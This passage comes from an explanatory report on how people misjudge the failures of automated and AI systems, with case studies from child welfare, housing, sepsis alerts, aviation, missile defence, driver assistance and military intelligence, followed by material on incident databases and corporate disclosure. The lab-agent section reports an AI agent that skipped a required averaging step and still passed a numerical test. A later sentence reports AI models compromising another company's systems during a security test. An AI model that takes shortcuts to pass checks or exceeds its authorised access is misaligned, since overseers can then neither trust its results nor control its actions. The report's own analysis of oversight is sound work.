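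Some of the database queries that supplied the models returned zero when the true value was higher, so a family's past contact with child welfare could be left out of the calculation even though the worker could still read about it in the county's data system. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that call workers did not know about it.

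*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to compare the scores call workers saw with the scores the tool should have given. It would have been unethical to show workers false scores on purpose. The study covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice, leaving out, for example, those that the law required the county to investigate. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high.

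Workers paid attention to the tool, though they did not always follow it. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but among reports that warranted a mandatory flag, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

| What the worker saw | What the tool should have shown | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory flag | Flag or no flag | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | No flag | 57% |
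| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

The investigators' later decisions suggest that workers were right to screen in so many of the reports whose scores were too low. Among screened-in reports with a score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted more than half of the families for services when the score was too low, and 15% when it was not. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that caseworkers do not see the score, so the investigators were not just following it.

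De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can catch a tool's errors, but their results could occur without anyone noticing an error. A worker who disregarded the score and read the family's records would also screen in more of the families whose history the tool had dropped. The workers cannot all have been disregarding the tool, because it changed decisions overall. Still, the data cannot distinguish a worker who thinks a particular score is too low from one who gives every score little weight, and only the first has a correct belief about when the tool fails.

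In their follow-up, Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 14,475 reports. When the displayed score was too low, workers screened in the report 27 percentage points more often than reports for which the same score was correct. The gap fell to 12 points once the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and features of the report such as the allegations and the children's ages. Workers corrected much less for scores that were too high, screening in those reports only about 4 points less often.

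The paper suggests that staff may prefer making an unnecessary visit over missing a child at risk, and that wrongly high scores may be harder to spot. The nature of the fault may also have mattered, because scores that were too low had left out worrying information that a worker could find in the records, while scores that were too high had probably left out reassuring information, which people may be less likely to look for.

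The follow-up found no sign that earlier practice without the tool explained the workers' success, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had thought it might. On reports without a mandatory flag, a score that was too low raised the screen-in rate by about 14 points among senior workers (who had done the job before the tool arrived), 15 among those hired later and 14 among temporary staff. Access to the original records is a more likely explanation, since all three groups had it.

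Good decisions about individual families did not get the tool repaired, and may have delayed the repair. Bainbridge pointed out that automation can camouflage faults, but at the hotline people may have hidden the tool's fault. A family whose score was too low often got a visit anyway, so there was less reason to ask what was wrong with the score.

### What the workers thought the tool missed

After the tool had been in use for about five years, Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors at the same hotline. The staff complained mainly that the tool used too little information about the allegation. The county had added broad categories such as "neglect" in 2018, after workers asked for them, but the tool still didn't use the details a caller gave.

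Child welfare workers described several kinds of case in which the algorithm's score could mislead. One high score seemed to come from the history of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. A low score took no account of a relative who was visiting the child and who featured in the caller's allegations. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other repeatedly, and each report could raise the score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to a family's present situation.

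A worker can recognise the condition for each of these failures during a call, so the beliefs were useful. But some of the workers' other beliefs were wrong. Some thought listing more people in a report always raised the score, but listing more children lowers it. Workers also thought the tool used public welfare records, but it had stopped using them in November 2018. One worker told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then added two new ones to a report and saw its score rise.

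Staff had to work out most of this themselves. The county published technical documents online but deliberately told its workers little about the model, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers responded by betting on scores before they appeared, and by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They could learn from these sensible experiments what affected the score, but not whether it was right.

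The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as a prediction of long-term involvement with child welfare. The call workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now. One supervisor cited high scores for truant teenagers as an example of scores that were plainly wrong. A more accurate model would not settle this disagreement. If such a teenager enters foster care within two years, the developer can count the score as a success, while the supervisor can still call it useless for deciding whether to send an investigator today.

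Some workers followed scores they disagreed with. They believed the county's analysts were watching how often they overrode mandatory flags, and one participant said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers also had to explain each override in writing, which was meant partly as a way to report errors. Those who reported errors this way said the replies mostly explained why the score had been right, and some gave up.

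Watching people work also revealed errors in their accounts of themselves that interviews alone would have missed. One call worker told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then saw the same worker switch from screening a report out to screening it in because the score was high, though below the mandatory threshold.

### Beliefs without authority or time

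Staff reported similar discouragement in a US county that uses an algorithm to decide who gets scarce housing. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, spoke to 21 people about it: four county outreach workers who used it daily, five staff of non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The algorithm uses county records to estimate three risks if a person goes without housing for the next 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, a psychiatric inpatient stay and a jail booking. It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the person's waiting list. The county can house fewer than half of those who need it, so a low score may mean no housing at all.

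Workers described scores that they believed were wrong. A man with schizophrenia who had stayed in abandoned houses for two years scored only three. One worker said such a score could result when a person who goes to the emergency room every week moves into a tent and stops going, because the records improve while the person's health gets worse. Participants also said that free clinics and medical outreach teams keep no records that the algorithm could use.

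Kuo and colleagues did not check these scores against what later happened to the people concerned, and they spoke to only four county workers. A score of three could also accurately predict emergency visits and jail bookings but measure need poorly. When workers doubted a score, they could officially run an alternative questionnaire or file a special request for priority. But one worker said of the questionnaire, "we're really not supposed to do that", and a request took the individual worker a great deal of effort. The same worker said that the model's developers had told a supervisor not to ask how it calculated scores.

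A correct belief about a failure prevents harm only if the person who holds it can act on it. In the hypothetical haemorrhage example, the tool makes 40 errors on 100 post-surgical scans. Suppose a radiologist recognises 36 of them but overrules the tool in only a quarter of those cases, because the hospital questions anyone who overrules it often. That radiologist corrects 9 errors, while a colleague who recognises only 20 but can overrule the tool freely corrects 20. Training the first radiologist to recognise all 40 would correct only one more error. Lack of time has the same effect, since a radiologist who can reread only 9 doubtful scans can correct at most 9 errors.

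Deployers still have reasons to limit overrides. Operators are sometimes wrong about a tool, as the call workers were about the number of children, and unrestricted overrides let them act on those mistakes. When housing is scarce, moving one person up the list moves somebody else down, and an outreach worker who knows one client well may know nothing about the others. Requiring approval also does not necessarily prevent operators from overriding a tool. In Allegheny County in 2016 and 2017, workers needed a supervisor's agreement to screen out a report with a mandatory flag, yet they and their supervisors screened out 43% of the reports that were flagged by mistake.

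Reviewing overrides is a better safeguard than counting them. If one worker overrides 20 scores and is right about 18, while another overrides five and is wrong about all of them, a count makes the first worker look like the problem. A review of the cases would identify the second, and might also show the developer 18 scoring errors.

### Two clinical systems from around 2020

Two well-known clinical studies found problems that no one had expected from the developers' accuracy figures. Those figures are now out of date because the developers later changed both systems or how clinics used them.

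Epic, whose software manages patient records in many US hospitals, supplied a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, reported an area of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis.

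About one alert in eight was correct (843 of 6,971). Most of those 843 patients had received antibiotics promptly anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one in every 38 patients with an alert. Nurses could see the false alarms, but a hospital could count the 1,709 missed cases only by reviewing its records, as the researchers did. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it, according to the health news site STAT.

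Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was highly accurate on good photographs of the retina, but it rejected poor ones as a precaution. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google describe its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses gave it. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly for taking photographs, a problem that a test on stored photographs could not have revealed.

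Under the study's rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph in which they could see no sign of disease, but they could not use their own judgment in place of the missing result. Slow internet connections also limited how many patients a clinic could screen in a day. The researchers later changed the rules so that eye specialists could review rejected images before any referral. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported that the system was about 95% accurate in Thai primary-care clinics, similar to the specialists who checked its work. Greater accuracy on good photographs would not have solved the nurses' problem, which had come largely from the lighting, the internet connection and the referral rule.

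### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Operators may have to check how an AI agent worked as well as what it produced. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory for the research institute Data & Society. Biologists and computer scientists at the laboratory test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks.

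In one task, the agent had to use video data on fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a light on and off. This meant averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. The agent skipped the first step and used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

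Suppose five flies move at 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14 millimetres per second, and an agent is asked for their average speed, which is 10. If it reports only the third fly's speed, its answer is correct. If it reports only the fifth's, its answer is 40% too high. A developer who scores only the final answer would count the first result as evidence that the agent can do the task, and would be surprised by the second.

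Another error was harder to see. To label the moments when a fly's leg is on the ground, the agent has to combine files from different programming environments. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that overlooks the difference puts every label one video frame off. The code still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher, Ryo, quickly checked this kind of work by plotting the left and right front legs to see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. This check can reveal that the agent is using the wrong data, but it can miss a one-frame shift because the legs may still alternate.

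Even people who test agents regularly can mispredict them. The team debated how much of the method to put into the instructions, since detailed instructions might "smuggle a solution" into the test and make the agent look more capable than it would be for a scientist who wrote a short request. Ryo expected short instructions to make the agent explore more and so produce more output. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, and it produced more output and cost more to run with detailed ones.

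Checking the procedure takes time that operators may not have. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read them. A pause button is little help to users who cannot tell what the agents have done or when to press it. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that deployers provide time and training for oversight and specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or require it to rerun a task.

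The laboratory team was unusually well placed to catch these failures because finding them was its job. A scientist with a deadline might have accepted the fly result because it was numerically correct. The fieldwork shows that such errors happen and can pass a test, but it gives no failure rates.

### Why field studies rarely isolate causes

Observation reveals conditions that nobody thought to include in a test or questionnaire, such as a clinic room that nurses cannot darken. It is much worse at showing which of several conditions caused a result.

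Real failures do not affect cases at random. The fault in the hotline's system could lower a family's score only if the family had a history that could be lost, so families whose scores were too low already differed from the others before any worker saw the scores. This is why the estimated effect fell from 27 points to 12 when Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for other differences. The remaining effect could still reflect factors missing from their data, such as a caller's tone of voice.

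Comparisons between workplaces are even weaker. Call workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong flags, while the housing workers felt unable to do much about scores they distrusted. Differences in authority may explain this, but the two groups also had different tools and information, and the researchers used different methods. The agencies that admit researchers may also be unusual. De-Arteaga et al. and Kawakami et al. both praise Allegheny County for openness they consider rare.

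Outside researchers also depend on the deployer for their data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) describes how one team had to repeat its study of the hotline. County staff told the team that the county used a different dataset and prepared it differently, and they sent new scores that corrected for the fault.

Random assignment solves some of these problems. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in their own projects and decided at random whether each task allowed AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak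 evidence about current ones. But random assignment gave the researchers the fair comparison they needed to measure how wrong the programmers' belief was.

Trials are rarer where mistakes can injure people. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one at a different child-protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for some reported families, chosen at random, and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to focus on facts it did not include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

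This is good evidence that a score can help people who are free to disagree with it, but weaker evidence that the freedom itself helped, because every team had it. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than a rule based on the score alone would have, but this estimate relies on statistical modelling because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group without human decisions. To test the effect of the freedom directly, researchers could give every team the same score and randomly choose which teams need permission to depart from it.

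## Accident investigations and incident reports

Unlike field researchers, accident investigators can often obtain a manufacturer's design documents, compare them with the manuals and training that operators received, and check both against recordings of what happened. Two of the best-documented cases, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 and the Patriot missile losses of 2003, involved conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote and does not learn from data. These cases provide little evidence about how people misjudge a learned model, but they show how a false belief about failure can go uncorrected through both design review and training.

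### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which pushed the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was enough to activate it. Pilots could counter the software with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

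Boeing knew that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training would be, and it depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it at once. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is to switch off the electric trim and trim by hand.

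Boeing tested in a simulator how pilots handled an MCAS fault, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly, not by feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. The pilots felt the force on the control column and saw the trim wheel turn. They did not experience the other effects of a bad sensor, such as the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, or the alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments show different readings.

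The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX found that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds if MCAS, an automated flight-control system, activated when it shouldn't. Boeing's own records described a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The committee also found that Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2016 to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, so most pilots did not know the system existed.

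False sensor readings set off MCAS on three flights. The first landed safely. The next day, 29 October 2018, the same aircraft crashed as Lion Air flight 610, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

| What Boeing expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the column would reveal the fault | The stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts were also active on all three flights |
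| Pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser | MCAS acted in bursts of about 10 seconds and paused after pilots trimmed |
| Pilots would immediately trim away the extra force | All three crews trimmed, but the Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first burst |
| Pilots would follow the memorised procedure | The first crew switched off the trim after several bursts and the Ethiopian crew after two, while the crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 bursts one by one |

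Boeing relied on pilots as the main check on a false sensor reading, and the FAA accepted its mistaken belief that they could handle one. That belief left the pilots badly prepared. It also weakened the other safeguards because it had kept the hazard rating down.

The crew of the first flight diagnosed the problem by experiment. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the trouble return almost immediately and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. Indonesia's final accident report found that the maintenance log did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser procedure, so the next crew could not learn from it that switching off the electric trim had stopped the problem.

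Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. Knowing about the failure was not enough for the Ethiopian crew once their aircraft had become so hard to control. They discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the nose was already trimmed too far down, and Ethiopia's preliminary report records the first officer saying that the manual trim was not working. The data are consistent with the crew then restoring power to the electric trim, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

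Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued in its comments that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Both positions are compatible with a bad design. If nine in ten crews would recover from such a failure, any particular crew could have saved its aircraft, but the fleet would still lose about one aircraft for every ten sensor failures.

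### The Patriot losses in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects by radar and can fire automatically or on an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

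In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry on the Tornado. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board concluded that they should have been much tighter, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have.

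The crew had a second check, identification friend or foe, in which the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two modes it could have used. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

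Other people in the military already knew that both checks were unreliable. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found a lasting fix. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that tests had also shown the Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. The Army did not fully correct these errors in later software, and its training did not explain them.

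The Patriot crew wrongly believed that an object the computer classified as a missile was almost certainly a missile. Humans made the decision to fire so that they could catch such errors, but the crew's belief kept that check from working. Unlike Boeing's engineers, who had misjudged the pilots, the crew misjudged the machine, and the Army had test results that could have corrected their belief.

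The conditions of the war also made rare errors much more important. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in an area with up to 60 Patriot batteries. The board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong engagement at each would produce three on average. A designer preparing for a mass missile attack could reasonably accept that error rate, but it was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly flights.

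The loss of the F/A-18 suggests that correcting one mistaken belief about a system can leave another in place. After the first accident, the Army kept launchers on standby. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the second accident in *Army of None* (2018). When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were available, without a separate order to fire. The officer apparently thought of readying the launchers as a step before the decision to fire, but in automatic mode it was the last step before firing.

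### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot uses learned models to interpret camera images. It steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated it from 2021 to April 2024. Of 956 reported crashes, NHTSA analysed 467 in detail after setting aside those with too little data or no clear connection to Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds.

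NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Tesla's Autopilot and what it could do. It blamed the combination of weak checks on drivers' attention and software that drivers could use in a wide range of conditions. It also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much. Drivers wrongly believed the car would deal with whatever appeared ahead, so they did not give the road the attention that Tesla's design depended on.

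Tesla responds that its manuals and on-screen messages tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert. It also publishes figures in which its cars travel further between crashes with Autopilot on than with it off. These figures do not establish that Autopilot is safer, because people use it mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway. NHTSA's cases prove that inattentive drivers crashed, but not that Autopilot raised the overall number of crashes.

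Knowing when a system fails does not always prevent an accident. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier where the motorway divides in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. He had told his family that the car steered towards that barrier, and data from the car showed that he had corrected it there before. The NTSB's 2020 report concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone when the car steered towards it again.

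In December 2023, before NHTSA closed its investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024 to find out whether the recall had worked, since cars with the new software had also crashed. Drivers had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could turn it off again. NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's more advanced product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It opened one case in October 2024 about crashes in glare, fog and dust, and another in October 2025 about cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

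In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which stops Autopilot from braking. He testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver entirely, argued that no car could have prevented the crash, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

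### A gun alert at a Baltimore County school

No official investigation of comparable depth exists for most recent AI failures, so the evidence comes from news reports and statements by those involved. On 20 October 2025, software made by Omnilert flagged a possible gun in security-camera footage outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with guns drawn, made Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. He had been holding an empty crisp packet.

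The alert had gone to the school district's security staff, who found no gun in the images and cancelled it. The principal mistakenly believed the alert was still live and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for help. The police therefore came even though the security staff had already caught the software's error.

Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended. The image had looked like a gun, so the company quickly passed it on for people at the district to assess. The superintendent also said the software had done its job, which was to alert people and let them decide. The county police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Allen said he had only been holding the packet with two hands and one finger out, and was afraid the officers would kill him.

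These accounts disagree more about what counts as a failure than about what happened. Suppose the software raises 200 alerts in a year and one shows a real gun. If people dismiss the other 199, the vendor can say the process worked every time. If one of the false alerts still reaches the police, the vendor's record is hardly affected, but police have pointed guns at a student. A vendor that counts human review as part of its product also needs to know what happens after the review, including whether a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

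### An AI-written report on a Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes a more dangerous near miss. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's summary of CNN's account, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report.

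They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official intelligence report, and circulated it.

The analyst mistakenly accepted the chatbot's conclusion about the cargo. Commanders then mistakenly treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Readers of a report in the usual format normally assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence. Here the format hid the fact that the main conclusion came from a chatbot, which removed a reason to check it, although officials eventually did. If the chatbot's answer had arrived as a chat transcript, someone might have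 questioned it days earlier.

The articles include almost nothing from the government. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a Defense Department official who declined to comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. All of these articles rely on CNN's four anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another.

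CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. Without knowing the product, outsiders cannot compare the analyst's expectations with the developer's. The developer may well have warned against this kind of use. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying their output.

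### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

Investigators know the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The crew of Lion Air 610 had never heard of MCAS and were dealing with several alerts at once, some of which pointed to a problem with airspeed or altitude, so switching off the trim was less obvious to them than it is to someone who has read about MCAS. Hindsight can distort judgments about developers too. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its models.

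It is fairer to judge the belief by whether someone could have tested it beforehand. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing could have given a false sensor reading to pilots who were not expecting one and timed their response. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for validating such assumptions. It noted that a joint study by the FAA and the aviation industry had found in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

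Investigations also concentrate on cases in which somebody was hurt, which are mostly cases in which human checks failed. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors, of which operators catch 95 and the other five cause accidents. The accident reports will describe only the five errors that operators missed, so a reader could conclude that operators are useless. Developers who learn about operators mainly from accident reports may make this mistake, and operators who learn about a system mainly from its worst failures may similarly underestimate the system.

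The missing near misses are often the most informative. The crew who landed the Lion Air aircraft safely had identified the fault and found a way to control it, but few people outside the airline would have heard about their flight if the aircraft had not crashed the next day. The public learned about the Chinese ship only because four people talked to a journalist. Operators who quietly correct an error, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did when they overrode scores that were too low, usually leave no report.

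Public databases try to gather more of these cases. The AI Incident Database, from which Gao and colleagues took their 874 cases, relies mainly on news stories. One recent entry concerns an AI medical scribe that reportedly added a false claim of illegal drug use to an Australian patient's record. Others concern police officers who abused licence-plate readers to track women they knew, though the readers themselves may have worked properly. One of those was added in September 2026 from a 2022 article, so a count by date of entry would place it almost four years too late.

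Automated collection finds more cases but can also pick up events in which no AI system failed. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database had compiled reports on 1,140 incidents by 2025, while a mostly automated tracker run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was adding about 330 incident reports a month. The gap reflects how the two collect cases more than how often AI fails. One entry in the OECD's tracker, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), is about a policy proposal, and according to its machine-written summary, no incident had occurred. The tracker includes hazards as well as incidents, so the entry may follow its rules, but it would be wrong to count it as a failure.

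The databases also don't usually record what anyone believed. A news story may establish that an AI scribe recorded a drug habit the patient didn't have, but it rarely includes the vendor's test results or mentions whether the doctor had expected such errors. The databases are therefore good for finding failure modes that a developer or deployer has overlooked, but they seldom help in working out whose beliefs were wrong.

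### What companies disclose

Developers and deployers have much of the missing information and decide how much of it to publish. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that both developers and users of AI reported too few of them. Company filings are one way to measure the gap, since companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about important risks and events.

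The finding that filings identified only 4 of 307 AI incidents comes from Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. The two independent researchers registered their method in advance. They began with 1,389 cases from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and kept the 307 that involved US-listed domestic companies, of which there were 21. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and put the strongest disclosure they found into one of four tiers:

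1. disclosure of the incident itself
2. disclosure of a directly related legal consequence
3. general language about risks from the same technology or the same kind of harm
4. nothing related

Four in 307 is 1.3%. This low rate is weak evidence that companies hide their AI failures, because filings exist to inform investors. A company with billions of dollars in revenue may judge that one harmful chatbot answer makes no difference to its share price and lawfully leave it out. The incidents in the database were also already public. The 307 cases came from only 21 companies, an average of almost 15 each, so the habits of a few large firms could account for most of the result.

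*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined whether companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in each of 1,901 incidents, either before or after the incident. Even with risks sorted into only seven broad domains, companies had never disclosed a risk in the relevant domain in 42% of cases. When disclosing any harm from AI counted as a match, the figure was still 26%.

These results are consistent with the very different figure of 4 in 307, because companies often mention a kind of risk but hardly ever mention the event itself. Almost half of the valid matches in *Whose Risks Count?* relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. If the maker of the hypothetical haemorrhage tool wrote that "our AI products may produce inaccurate results", that sentence could count as a match for a missed bleed, but a radiologist would not learn from it to look harder at scans of patients who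 have had brain surgery.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed British companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a disclosure that Jaworski classed as substantive. Across all years, seven reports disclosed any harm from AI. The language models found most of the relevant passages, but their labels matched those of human readers only moderately well, so the exact shares are uncertain.

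A company that hasn't reported a failure may not have known about it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test that had too few safeguards. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If they had not discovered these incidents earlier, a rule requiring them to report known failures would not have brought the incidents to light, because somebody first had to expect that kind of failure and look for it.

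Reporting rules could still change what companies do with the failures they find. US authorities already track aviation incidents and medical device failures, but there was no central database for AI when Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described calls for a national one. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes requiring companies to report certain incidents to an independent body. The non-profit MITRE already runs a confidential scheme for companies, but it concentrates on malicious acts such as tampering with a model. If a hospital found its scan reader failing after brain surgery, with no attacker involved, the failure would fall outside that focus.

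## What developers tell operators in writing

Developers describe possible failures in the manuals, labels and technical summaries that accompany a product. Unlike incident reports, these documents are written before anything has gone wrong, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. This makes them good evidence of what a developer believed when it released a system.

The format depends on the product. A medical device comes with instructions for use, which regulators treat as part of its labelling. A model card is a short description of what a model is for, how well it performed in tests and where it performed worse. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 and asked developers to report results separately for different groups and conditions. A system card is a longer report on a whole product, such as a chatbot together with its safety filters. Large language model developers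 often publish one when they release a model.

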